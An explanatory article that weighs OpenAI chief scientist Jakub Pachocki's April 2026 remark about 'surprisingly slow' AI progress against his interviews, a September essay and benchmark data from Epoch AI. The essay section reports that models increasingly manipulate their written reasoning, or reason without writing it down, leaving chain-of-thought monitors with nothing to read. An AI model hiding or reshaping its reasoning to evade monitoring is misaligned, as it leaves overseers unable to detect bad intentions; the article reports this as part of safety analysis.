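# OpenAI's chief scientist on "surprisingly slow" AI progress: the April 2026 remark and the evidence

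## What Pachocki said at the GPT-5.5 launch

On 23 April 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released a language model called GPT-5.5. On a press call about the model that day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the last few years of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) had been "surprisingly slow" and that much larger improvements were coming. Either claim could be true without the other.

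The claim about the past seems inconsistent with OpenAI's account of the period. In *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published the same day, the company wrote that over the past year it had seen AI "dramatically accelerate software engineering".

Pachocki runs research at OpenAI with Mark Chen, the chief research officer. OODA Loop's *The two people shaping the future of OpenAI's research*, quoting MIT Technology Review, calls them the firm's "twin heads of research". Pachocki holds a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Carnegie Mellon University and has led research projects at OpenAI since 2017. He became chief scientist in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever left. Announcing the change, OpenAI (2024) credited him with directing the development of GPT-4 and of OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. It also credited him with turning the company towards "scaling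 deep learning systems", which means making neural networks larger and training them with more computation. So he has spent years working on the view that scale brings progress. By the spring of 2026, according to The Decoder, an AI news site, his main project was what OpenAI calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a person a few days.

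### How the models are made

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. It predicts what comes next in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has had little training in carrying out tasks, and developers train it further.

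Much of that further training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model writes many attempts, a program checks which end in the right answer, and the adjustment makes the steps in those attempts more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through RL to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. People call it an agent if it also uses tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, and takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, is an agent.

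These stages move on different schedules. Companies pretrain a new base model only occasionally. The Next Web's article on the launch described GPT-5.5 as the first base model that OpenAI had fully retrained since GPT-4.5. Between those two models, OpenAI released several others, including GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Someone who thinks mainly about base models and someone who uses each new release could therefore disagree about how fast things moved over the same two years.

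### The press call

Most of the published quotations from the call come from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president. He called GPT-5.5 "a new class of intelligence", a phrase that also opens the company's announcement. But he also conceded that there were now so many model releases that people would probably struggle to tell them apart. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says new model adept at making AI better* (2026), which carries a report by the news agency AFP, quotes him describing GPT-5.5 as a real step forward, but "one step, and we expect to see many". Chen talked about people acting as "orchestrators" while models do the "heavy lifting". Mia Glaese, a vice president of research, described the outside testing of the model's safeguards against misuse in hacking and biological weapons.

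OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying subscribers that day, in ChatGPT and Codex, along with a more expensive version called GPT-5.5 Pro. Outside developers got access a day later. OpenAI marketed it as a model for agents, saying users could give it a messy task with several parts and leave it to plan, use tools and check its own work. It scored higher than GPT-5.4 on every test at the top of the announcement, mostly by a few percentage points.

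Much of the call was about AI that helps build AI. The OpenAI team said they had used Codex and GPT-5.5 itself in making GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sets up agentic superapp*, by Jason Hiner, who was on the call, connected this with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. In the one concrete case in the announcement, Codex studied several weeks of user traffic and wrote new rules for dividing work among the company's chips, after which the model produced text more than 20% faster. This made the model cheaper to run but not more intelligent. According to AFP, the executives went further and called GPT-5.5 one of the clearest steps yet towards models that speed up AI research.

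It is less clear what led Pachocki to talk about the pace of progress. Two of the reporters' questions are on record. Hiner asked Brockman whether GPT-5.5 would power the "superapp", a planned program that would combine ChatGPT, Codex and a web browser. At the end of the call, the journalist Alex Heath asked what OpenAI's human researchers would do once they had built an AI version of themselves, as he recounts in *I asked OpenAI's research leaders if AI will take their jobs* (2026). Neither is clearly the question Pachocki was answering. Tae Kim, a technology writer also on the call, posted a version of the answer that opens "Yes, we expect quite rapid continued progress", so a reporter had probably asked whether OpenAI expected the rapid releases to continue.

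### The wording and its variants

The fullest published version of the remark is in Kim's newsletter, in Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Pachocki began by saying that OpenAI saw "pretty significant improvements in the short term" and "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", and that he expected "the pace of AI capabilities improvement to keep increasing". He then said the sentence that made the headlines: "I would say the last few years have been surprisingly slow."

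TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported the same sentence with "the last two years" in place of "the last few years". Two years before the call was April 2024, a year after GPT-4 came out and a few months before o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. That period excludes GPT-4, whose development Pachocki had directed, and includes all of OpenAI's reasoning models. It also matches his time as chief scientist almost to the month. "The last few years" could include GPT-4, in which case he was describing a period as slow even though it contained one of the largest jumps the field had seen. Without a recording, there is no way to tell which version is correct, so a test of the remark has to allow for both.

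Most people have probably seen the remark in a shorter form. The Decoder's headline has him calling AI progress "surprisingly slow" and promising big leaps, and the article says that "recent" progress has been slow. Neither is false, but "recent" could easily mean the past few months, and both omit the expectation that the pace would "keep increasing". A reader of the headline might conclude that OpenAI's chief scientist thought AI was slowing down in April 2026. In Kim's version he says nearly the opposite, because a pace can only keep increasing if it is already increasing.

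The full remark contains a judgement that progress over the previous few years had fallen short of some reference rate, a claim that the pace was already rising, and a forecast of large gains. The first two are compatible because the average rate of progress over several years can be below the reference rate even while the rate is increasing. Suppose that a laboratory expected its models to gain ten points a year on some scale, and that they gained four, then five, then six. Progress was slower than expected in each of those years, but it was also speeding up.

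Pachocki did not say what r was, how to measure capability, or what dates he meant by "short term" and "medium term". Later that day, Kim asked Brockman to expand on the medium-term forecast. Brockman replied that OpenAI had managed something previously unthinkable every year and that "that's not stopping". He spoke of "step function" changes and, a moment later, of a "continuous curve of improvements", although a step function is not continuous. He said that research bets going back years were now producing results, and that OpenAI would need a lot more computing power. He gave no number for capability and no date.

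In answer to another question, Brockman said OpenAI plans its purchases of computing power around the capability it expects six, 12 and 18 months ahead. Heath reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was aiming for the automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by early 2028. None of the published accounts has Pachocki linking those dates to his short and medium term, though they may be what he meant.

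He also gave no reason for expecting the pace to rise, so others have offered explanations. The Decoder guessed that GPT-5.5 would serve as the base for a new generation of more efficient reasoning models, as GPT-4o had for o1, o3 and o4-mini. This is a sensible guess, and it fits Brockman's description of the model, in a podcast, as the end of a two-year research effort and "a beginning point". Kim's explanation was a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI, together with better training data and more computing power. Gains from a new base model could arrive in a burst and then tail off until the next base model, whereas a feedback loop might keep raising the pace.

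### What "slow" could mean

The simplest reading of "surprisingly slow" is that progress was slower than Pachocki himself had expected. On that reading, the remark is partly about his own expectations, and the relevant evidence is what he and other well-placed people had predicted beforehand. Showing that AI had improved quickly by ordinary standards would not refute it, because someone who expected a machine to be able to do his own job by 2025 would find almost any actual rate of progress slow.

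He might instead have meant that the last few years were slower than the years before them. Anyone with a consistent measure of capability can check that claim against the historical record, but it fits less well with the rest of what he said. If the pace had dropped below its earlier level and was now increasing, yearly gains must have fallen and then risen, for example from eight points to three, then four, then six. That could have happened, and the choice between "two years" and "few years" would then matter a great deal, because it determines when the slowdown began.

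The remaining possibility is that the models improved well enough but practical results were slow to follow. Brockman's interview partly supports this. He told Kim that all the benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the best models already scored near the maximum on the tests researchers use to compare them. That was an exaggeration, since GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's announcement. Brockman said the real metric was seeing "this stuff helping people", and that using agents to write software was "night and day" before and after December 2025. If that is right, most of the practical benefit came in the last five months of a period of several years, and someone judging by practical results could fairly call the whole period slow.

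Pachocki's own words count against this reading, however. He expected the pace of "AI capabilities improvement" to keep increasing, and that phrase refers to what models can do, not to what people have got out of them. He may have changed the subject between sentences. The wording alone best supports "slower than he expected". The other two readings are still worth testing, because people who saw only the headline could have taken it in any of the three ways.

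### The commercial setting

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 while AI companies were competing for business customers. The release came exactly seven weeks after that of GPT-5.4 on 5 March, though Sharon Goldman's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (2026) put the gap at six weeks. The headline of Nolan's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work* (2026) called GPT-5.4 "a direct shot at Anthropic", OpenAI's closest rival and the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had released its latest model a week before GPT-5.5.

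OpenAI's leaders had acknowledged to staff that the company was losing ground. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's progress should serve as a "wake-up call". "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, in remarks that the Wall Street Journal obtained and Quartz repeated. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, the company then changed its strategy to focus on business customers. On launch day, it told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and that the company had 9 million paying business users and 4 million active Codex users. Goldman took these figures as a response to the growing claim on social media that OpenAI had fallen behind.

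Figures published in May gave that story some support. Ramp, which manages business expenses, can see which AI suppliers its customers pay. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that in April 34.4% of those businesses paid for Anthropic's products and 32.3% for OpenAI's, the first time Anthropic had led. The gap is narrow, and the sample is one firm's customers. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) adds that 52% of the businesses using either supplier use both, and its *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* warned against treating Anthropic as the definitive leader. Still, businesses that already pay both suppliers can easily switch, so a promise about the next model has commercial value because customers who believe that "extremely significant" improvements are coming have a reason to stay.

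Investors were also listening. CTech reported that OpenAI was considering going public later in 2026 and was under pressure to show a clearer business model. OpenAI was also buying computing power on a scale that makes sense only if much better models are on the way. Kim told Brockman that Anthropic had insinuated this spending was reckless. Kim's newsletter is one example of how the forecast spread. His main conclusion from the call was that OpenAI was "set to go on a generational run", and he ended by naming the chipmakers that stood to gain.

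### How much weight the forecast can bear

Pachocki may have been sincere, but a senior officer of an AI company would be likely to say something of the kind on launch day whether or not progress was about to speed up, so his statement is weak evidence that it was. To use invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that progress will accelerate, and that the chief scientist would forecast acceleration with a probability of 95% if it were coming and 80% if it were not. Hearing the forecast should raise the listener's estimate to about 54%. If the second figure were 20%, because the speaker had nothing to sell and was habitually candid, the same forecast should raise it to about 83%. People who disagree about how far to trust company officers mostly disagree about that second figure. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026),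 published a month after the call, implied that it is high. The article accused both companies of "trading in hype and doom" in their predictions about work, to the point where outsiders could hardly tell what was coming.

The forecast is also vague. A company that releases a model every seven weeks will nearly always have something that a friendly judge could call "pretty significant". A forecaster who names neither a measure nor a date is unlikely to be wrong, so listeners have little reason to think he has been careful.

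There are also reasons to give Pachocki's remark weight. He sees results that outsiders do not, including models still in training, unpublished OpenAI experiments, and early signs of how a new base model responds to RL. If large gains were on the way, he would be among the first to know. People also generally give more credit to a statement that reflects badly on the speaker, and a chief scientist gains nothing obvious by calling the years of his own tenure slow. The remark did him little harm, though, because he was describing the whole field, competitors included, and describing past progress as slow makes the promised progress look better.

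If "slow" meant slower than he had expected, Pachocki was saying that he had overestimated progress, even though he could see unreleased work then too. That is a reason to discount his next forecast. He could answer that he had since learned from the error, or that he had better evidence by April 2026, but the published accounts of the call don't report him saying either.

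## What Pachocki said before and after the launch

If Pachocki meant that AI had progressed more slowly than he expected, his earlier statements should include a forecast of faster progress than occurred. He gave several interviews in the year before the launch and made forecasts in most of them.

### His forecasts in 2025

In the earliest of these interviews, in May 2025, Pachocki told the journal Nature that AI had passed milestones much faster than he expected since AlphaGo mastered the board game Go in 2016, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence*. Solving mathematics problems was one example. As a student, he had thought a program able to master Go was a long way off. These comments covered a longer period than his remark eleven months later, when he called the recent past surprisingly slow.

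His forecasts in that interview were fairly modest. He expected "substantial progress" in autonomous research by the end of the decade and thought systems able to write software "almost autonomously" might arrive in 2025. Briefly's *'AI models are capable of novel research'* quotes him saying that OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, could at the time work unsupervised for "10 or 20 minutes".

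By August he sounded more confident. An OpenAI model had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In the OpenAI podcast episode *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025), Pachocki said that a big computer coming up with ideas that change our understanding of the world was "not that far away". Later that month, in a talk at Berkeley called *Automating Discovery* (2025), he said he expected the models' raw intellectual ability to keep improving, "maybe more rapidly than before". In April 2026 he gave reporters a firmer version of a forecast he had already made in public.

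Pachocki spent much of the Berkeley talk on what the models still lacked. At a programming contest in Tokyo, where entrants spent ten hours on one very hard problem, OpenAI's system finished second to a human who found an approach the system had not tried. At the Olympiad, the model solved five problems perfectly but made no progress on the sixth, which also needed a fairly new idea. He thought the models lacked the same ability in both cases, the ability to come up with new ideas, and that OpenAI was pursuing it because research depends on it.

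On the podcast, Pachocki said that holding a conversation, solving mathematics problems and doing research had once all felt like much the same goal but had turned out to be "quite distinct capabilities". In a Polish interview, *Wewnętrzny monolog naszych maszyn! Moja droga* (2025), he recalled that when people used to ask him how they would know artificial intelligence was close, he answered that a model would win an olympiad gold medal. A model then won one, but it still couldn't do research by itself. If he had expected the two abilities to arrive together, he may have been surprised by how early the first came and how long the second was taking. That could explain why progress seemed both fast and slow to him, though this is a guess and he doesn't say so in any of these interviews.

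He also admitted at Berkeley that he may have caused some of the delay. He had long been reluctant to move OpenAI's research quickly into tool use because he wanted to improve the models' core intelligence first, and he said it was unclear whether that had been right. Agents depend on tools, so moving to tool use earlier might have produced useful agents sooner.

In the Polish interview, he predicted that AI would build useful programs, write books or make discoveries "before the end of next year". The interview came out in September 2025, which would put the deadline at the end of 2026, but he and the interviewer discuss o1 as the latest breakthrough, so they probably spoke months earlier. The Information reports that in October he set out two targets, the research intern by September 2026 and the full researcher by March 2028. Altman still held both targets at the launch.

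A full researcher by March 2028 is considerably more ambitious than "substantial progress" by 2030, even allowing for the vagueness of the earlier phrase, so Pachocki's forecasts moved earlier during 2025. By the day of the press call, none of them had clearly failed. Software written "almost autonomously" had arguably arrived a few months late, and the other deadlines were still in the future. If progress had disappointed him, it had fallen short of an expectation he formed before 2025.

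### The interviews of March and April 2026

On 20 March 2026, MIT Technology Review published Heaven's (2026) interview with Pachocki, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. Pachocki said models would soon be able to work "indefinitely in a coherent way just like people do", and that eventually there would be "a whole research lab in a data center", with people still setting the goals. He thought OpenAI already had most of what it needed to get there.

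The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports Pachocki saying that a year earlier he had typed all his code by hand, without even using autocomplete. He said AI could now do over a weekend the kind of experiment that would once have taken him a week to code, but he still wouldn't let it design a complex system. That is a striking change for one year, but it is one man's account of his own habits, and by his own description he was a late adopter. Some of the change may be him catching up with tools that other programmers already used.

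The podcast Unsupervised Learning released a longer interview with Pachocki on 9 April, two weeks before the press call. The quotations here come from The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, which its editors tidied for readability, so his exact words may have differed. Asked whether OpenAI's research targets still looked right, Pachocki said the biggest change of the past few months was the growth of coding tools, and that even "explosive" was an understatement. OpenAI now used Codex for most of its coding. He took this as a sign that the company was on track.

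Results in mathematics had also impressed Pachocki. A group of mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists had released unpublished problems from their daily work, with a week to solve them, and OpenAI tried them on a model that was still in training. One problem was from the field of Pachocki's doctorate. He said he had seen the model produce ideas in about an hour that he would have been proud to have in a week or two.

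But he didn't expect any system in 2026 to succeed if someone simply told it to improve the models or solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. It would need a specific technical idea to work on. OpenAI's internal models had contributed a few useful research ideas of their own, which he called very small compared with what he expected later.

He also gave a reason, missing from the published accounts of the press call, for expecting the pace to rise. He said models now did so much of OpenAI's research work that the quality of the current model was becoming "a determining factor in the pace of our research progress". Tae Kim proposed this feedback loop after the launch, and the remark is evidence for Kim's explanation over The Decoder's guess about a new base model.

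His other reason for optimism was that OpenAI had, he said, seen encouraging signs in extending RL to very long tasks and to tasks that are hard to grade. RL is harder to apply in law or medicine, where no program can easily check the answer, than in mathematics. Pachocki argued that very long tasks raise the same difficulty even in mathematics. Even if anyone can check the answer to a problem that takes a year, that doesn't help a model decide what to do on the first day. If models learned to judge partial progress, they would get better at both kinds of task. He said that models able to work alone for a couple of days were not very far off.

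These remarks give more detail about what "extremely significant" improvements might be than Greg Brockman gave on launch day. In his answer to Key Context, Brockman came closest to an explanation when he said that OpenAI was improving "every single piece of the pipeline" and trying to make the results useful in the real world. Almost any technology company could say that of its next product. He didn't name a task that future models would be able to do and GPT-5.5 would not. He may have been protecting unreleased work, but his answer still adds no evidence for the forecast.

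### Whether "explosive" and "slow" conflict

Pachocki used "explosive" to describe coding tools over a few months, and he may have meant how much people used them as well as how good they were. Two weeks later, he described progress in AI generally over two years or more as "slow". A burst in the last few months need not contradict that second remark.

Pachocki also said on the podcast that his timelines for highly capable models had shortened, which is harder to reconcile with "surprisingly slow" because someone who finds progress disappointing normally pushes his dates back. The two statements can both be true if his expectations moved twice. Suppose that in 2023 he expected a certain system by 2026, that by early 2025 he had pushed the date back to 2032, and that by April 2026 he had brought it forward to 2028. His timeline would have shortened by four years, but progress would still be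 two years behind what he first expected.

Those dates are invented, but some evidence supports each half of the pattern. His forecasts did move earlier during 2025. On the podcast, he recalled that when OpenAI saw its first reasoning models work, he and his colleagues thought the world would probably change significantly over the next two or three years. He later dated those first results to mid-2023, so that period would have ended by about mid-2026. In April 2026, he said that OpenAI was only beginning to deploy models that could transform the economy.

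This is the best candidate for the expectation behind "surprisingly slow", but it is weak evidence. It is a vague prediction recalled from memory in an edited transcript, and many people would say that AI had changed the world significantly by April 2026. It fits the wording "the last few years" a little better than TechCrunch's "the last two years".

He may also have called past progress slow because he expects enormous gains soon, which would tend to make earlier gains look small in hindsight, whatever he predicted at the time. That would not really explain why he found the slowness surprising.

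### "An Alien Mind"

On 6 September 2026, three days after releasing a model called GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026). The essay opens in mid-2023 with a research project called RLSlow, whose first results convinced him that reasoning models would keep improving as OpenAI put more computation into training them. He and a colleague, Szymon, spent that night at the office thinking about the prospect of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime" and how to alert people to it. "In our lifetime" is a far looser forecast than "two or three years", and because his two recollections of the same period differ so much, it is hard to be confident about how fast he then expected progress to be.

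He forecast in the essay that "this speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement", and based this on unpublished internal results. If development continued on its current path, he wrote, the systems of the next few years would probably bring jumps in capability "of equal or larger magnitude" and would increasingly drive their own development. This is slightly weaker than his expectation in April that the pace would keep increasing, because a steady pace would be enough to produce equal jumps.

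He also described past progress differently. He worried that nobody was prepared for "a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence", which implies that progress had already been rapid, though he had recently called those years slow. He may have changed his mind over the summer, but it is at least as likely that he was judging the pace by a different standard, because progress can disappoint a scientist who expected more and still be much too fast for governments.

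Pachocki attributes most of the progress to computing power. He sees new algorithms largely as discoveries that researchers make while training larger systems. He also says that current methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure, which is similar to what he noticed in the 2025 contests. If he is right, test scores will tend to rise faster than usefulness. Progress also depends on OpenAI's choices. He thought the company could make its models better at mathematics research in particular, but it was prioritizing recursive self-improvement (RSI) and automating alignment research.

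Most of the essay is about alignment. For Pachocki, the central difficulty is that a model may learn to behave well in the situations its trainers thought of and then behave badly in new ones. More capable models encounter more new situations. No satisfactory theory predicts what a model will do, so developers have to check, and OpenAI does this mainly by reading the model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought".

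The method depends on OpenAI rewarding a model for good results while trying not to grade the reasoning that leads to them. The model then has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its written reasoning, where anyone monitoring it can look for one. In April, Pachocki said on the podcast that the method gave him a lot of hope, partly because models that reason for longer leave more to inspect. By September, he was writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing".

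He gave several reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and trainers have to grade many of those messages, so it is harder to keep graded and ungraded text separate. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning. And because of better pretraining, they can do much more without writing any reasoning down, which leaves a monitor nothing to read. Pachocki thought researchers might still fix this, for instance by combining the written reasoning with signals from inside the network. Until they did, he expected progress in AI "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", a limit he had not mentioned in his April remark.

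He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected, and hoped, that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also wrote that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling when needed, as it had briefly done that summer. In July he had already signed an open letter asking the American government to pace the development of AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

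### Predicting speed and wanting it

Journalists quickly noticed the tension between the essay and OpenAI's conduct. Constantin pointed out that OpenAI had published figures the same day on how much work its agents were doing for its researchers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called part of the argument circular, because Pachocki's strongest reason for quickly training smarter models was to defend against the dangers of other smart models. Kahn also found it somewhat contradictory that Pachocki wanted the industry to slow down.

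Pachocki had tried to answer the second complaint in advance. He wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards RSI because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, and that this did not mean he thought a great acceleration was the right course for researchers collectively. The position is coherent, since someone can predict a harmful race, campaign for limits on everyone, and keep competing in the meantime because others would continue without him. But OpenAI is one of a handful of companies that set the pace of AI, so its work helps to make his prediction come true, and when he predicts rapid progress he is partly describing his own plans.

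In September, Pachocki made the forecast conditional on development continuing along its current path. If laboratories slow down, as he hopes, and the big gains don't arrive on time, he will not have been wrong about the technology. The April forecast had no such condition, and nothing in the published accounts of the call suggests that he considered the coming improvements dangerous. But he had already said on the podcast that the industry must be prepared to make trade-offs and "possibly slow down development", so he was worried before the launch.

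One OpenAI employee, who posts as vie, wrote that this attitude had been common inside the company all along but had not shown in its public communications. The comment appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), a long and mostly admiring commentary. Mowshowitz thought Pachocki's essay was probably the best account of the situation by anyone inside a major laboratory. He disputed its claim that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, and he considered having AI do the alignment research the worst available plan. He also wanted firm commitments from OpenAI, whose default, he thought, was still to move quickly towards recursive self-improvement.

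The essay appears to be Pachocki's latest public statement on the pace of AI as of early December 2026.

### How far his testimony goes

His record makes it more likely that he was sincere in April. He had made similar forecasts for months, in settings where he had no new model to sell, and someone who only wanted to please customers and investors would have had little reason to ask the industry to slow down. But Sam Altman shared the essay and called it important, according to Constantin, and investors can also take a warning that a company's technology may soon be dangerously powerful as a claim about how capable it is.

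Pachocki's repeated forecasts add limited evidence because his interviews and essay all draw on what he has seen inside OpenAI. Brockman's confidence presumably rests on many of the same experiments, so if those were misleading, all of their forecasts would be wrong. Agreement from researchers at a rival laboratory, who had seen different results, would be stronger evidence.

Pachocki knows best what he meant by "surprisingly slow", but none of these interviews includes the follow-up question that could have settled it. He can see unreleased models, so his word carries some weight on what is coming, although nobody outside OpenAI can check the "internal results" behind it until the company releases something built on them. He has much less of an advantage in judging past progress, because GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5.5 are all public and outsiders have tested them.

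## What capability tests show about the pace

If Pachocki meant that AI progress was slower in the last few years than in the years before them, public test results mostly contradict the claim. On the two measures that cover the whole period, models improved markedly faster from 2024 onwards than before. The best evidence for slow progress comes from the eighteen months after GPT-4, most of which fall outside the two years in TechCrunch's version of the remark.

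AI progress is hard to compare across years because a single benchmark usually can't measure both older and newer models. The models of 2026 usually all score near the maximum on a test that separated those of 2023, while nearly every 2023 model would have scored zero on a test hard enough for the 2026 models. Two research groups have found ways around this. Epoch AI, which collects data on the development of AI, links many benchmarks into one scale. METR, which tests how well models carry out long tasks by themselves, compares their performance with the time human experts need for the same work.

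### How Epoch's index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines several dozen benchmarks, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder ones.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

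expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is 50% when C equals D, close to 100% when C is well above D, and close to zero when C is well below D.

The slope matters because the same improvement can look large on one benchmark and small on another. Epoch's example uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of about 145, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. An improvement from 140 to 150 on the index should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Progress would therefore look more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

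Epoch estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty and slope of every benchmark together, choosing the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. Models with scores on several benchmarks link models that were not tested on the same ones. Suppose a 2023 model and a 2024 model both have scores on an easy benchmark, and the 2024 model and a 2026 model both have scores on a hard one. The 2024 model then connects the other two, even though they have no useful benchmark in common. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so it does not assume that capability rises faster in later years.

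The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. GPT-4 scores about 126, roughly 24 points below GPT-5. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's measure, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

A single number doesn't show how a model's performance varies by task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that uses images. Companies can also train their models with particular benchmarks in mind, which inflates the result.

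*General capability*, a forum post, makes the more basic objection that the steps on the ECI are equal only because the statistical model makes them equal. The same is true of IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. This is a problem for any claim about speed, because saying that 15 points a year is faster than 8 assumes that a point represented the same gain in 2023 as in 2026. No adjustment to the index would remove the problem, but a second measure in different units can reduce it, such as METR's, which uses human working time.

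### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace among 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Seventeen of them set a new high on the index when they came out. Epoch fitted one straight line to those seventeen scores, then two lines that met at the date giving the best fit, 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

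Pachocki spoke on 23 April 2026, so "the last two years" began about two weeks after the estimated change. Over two years, the old rate of 8 points a year would have produced a gain of 16 points, while 15 points a year would produce 30. The actual gain was a little larger. The table uses scores from Epoch AI's more recent analysis, which uses data from 1 September 2026.

| Best model on 23 April | Year | ECI | Gain over the year |
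|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 126.2 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | 127.6 | 1.4 |
| o3 | 2025 | 147.1 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 2026 | 161.7 | 14.6 |

The best score on this index rose by 34 points in the two years before the press call, about 1.4 times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That was the index's fastest two-year rise up to then. If TechCrunch's wording is right and Pachocki meant "slower than before", he was wrong by a wide margin.

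Seventeen data points are not many, however, and Epoch repeatedly resampled them to test how much the results depended on them. The 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier pace and 13 to 18 for the later one. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The date of the speed-up is much less certain than "8 April" suggests, since the interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The best estimate falls so close to the start of Pachocki's two years partly by luck.

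Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch used two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. The two lines scored better than the single line in 90% of the resamples on one criterion and about 80% on the other. Epoch did not compare them with a smooth curve, which would represent a gradual acceleration with no turning point.

Ho and colleagues had already run a similar search and found a speed-up of 1.95 times, also from April 2024. But when they tested their method on simulated data with steady progress, it still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average. They concluded that the method was good for flagging possible accelerations but should not settle the matter alone. That seems right, since a sceptic could reasonably dismiss the bend in the index if it were the only evidence.

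### A harder test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published a week before the press call, applied a stricter test than the earlier work. It compared curves by how well they would have predicted later results, rather than by how well they fitted results already known. A complicated curve can nearly always fit past results, but it tends to predict badly if its extra bends only follow noise.

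The researchers tested eight candidate curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early results only and measured the error in its predictions for the following six months. Then they added the next result, refitted every curve, and repeated this to the end of the data. They also ran versions that corrected for the number of releases, because a company that releases more models can appear to be progressing faster when it is only reporting more often.

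Epoch checked whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. It had on the first three. The best predictions for those three came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For each measure, several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate.

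WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

Epoch cautions that the three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on both, and both are well suited to RL because a program can check the answers. In fields where answers are harder to check, the speed-up may have been smaller or absent. Pachocki similarly wrote in his September essay that current methods improve easily measured abilities fastest. If he judges progress by something like the ability to come up with a new research idea,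 he may have seen much less acceleration than benchmarks show.

But the caveat doesn't show that progress is "slower than before". That would require some broad ability to have improved more slowly after 2024 than it did earlier. None of Epoch's four measures shows such a slowdown, and even WeirdML rose at a steady rate.

Epoch's September update puts the pace of reasoning models at 14 points a year since September 2024, and that of other models at 6. These figures replace the earlier 15 and 8, although they don't quite measure the same thing. The line for non-reasoning models starts with GPT-4, which leaves out 2022, and runs to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. One of the thirteen models behind the reasoning line came out after GPT-5.5.

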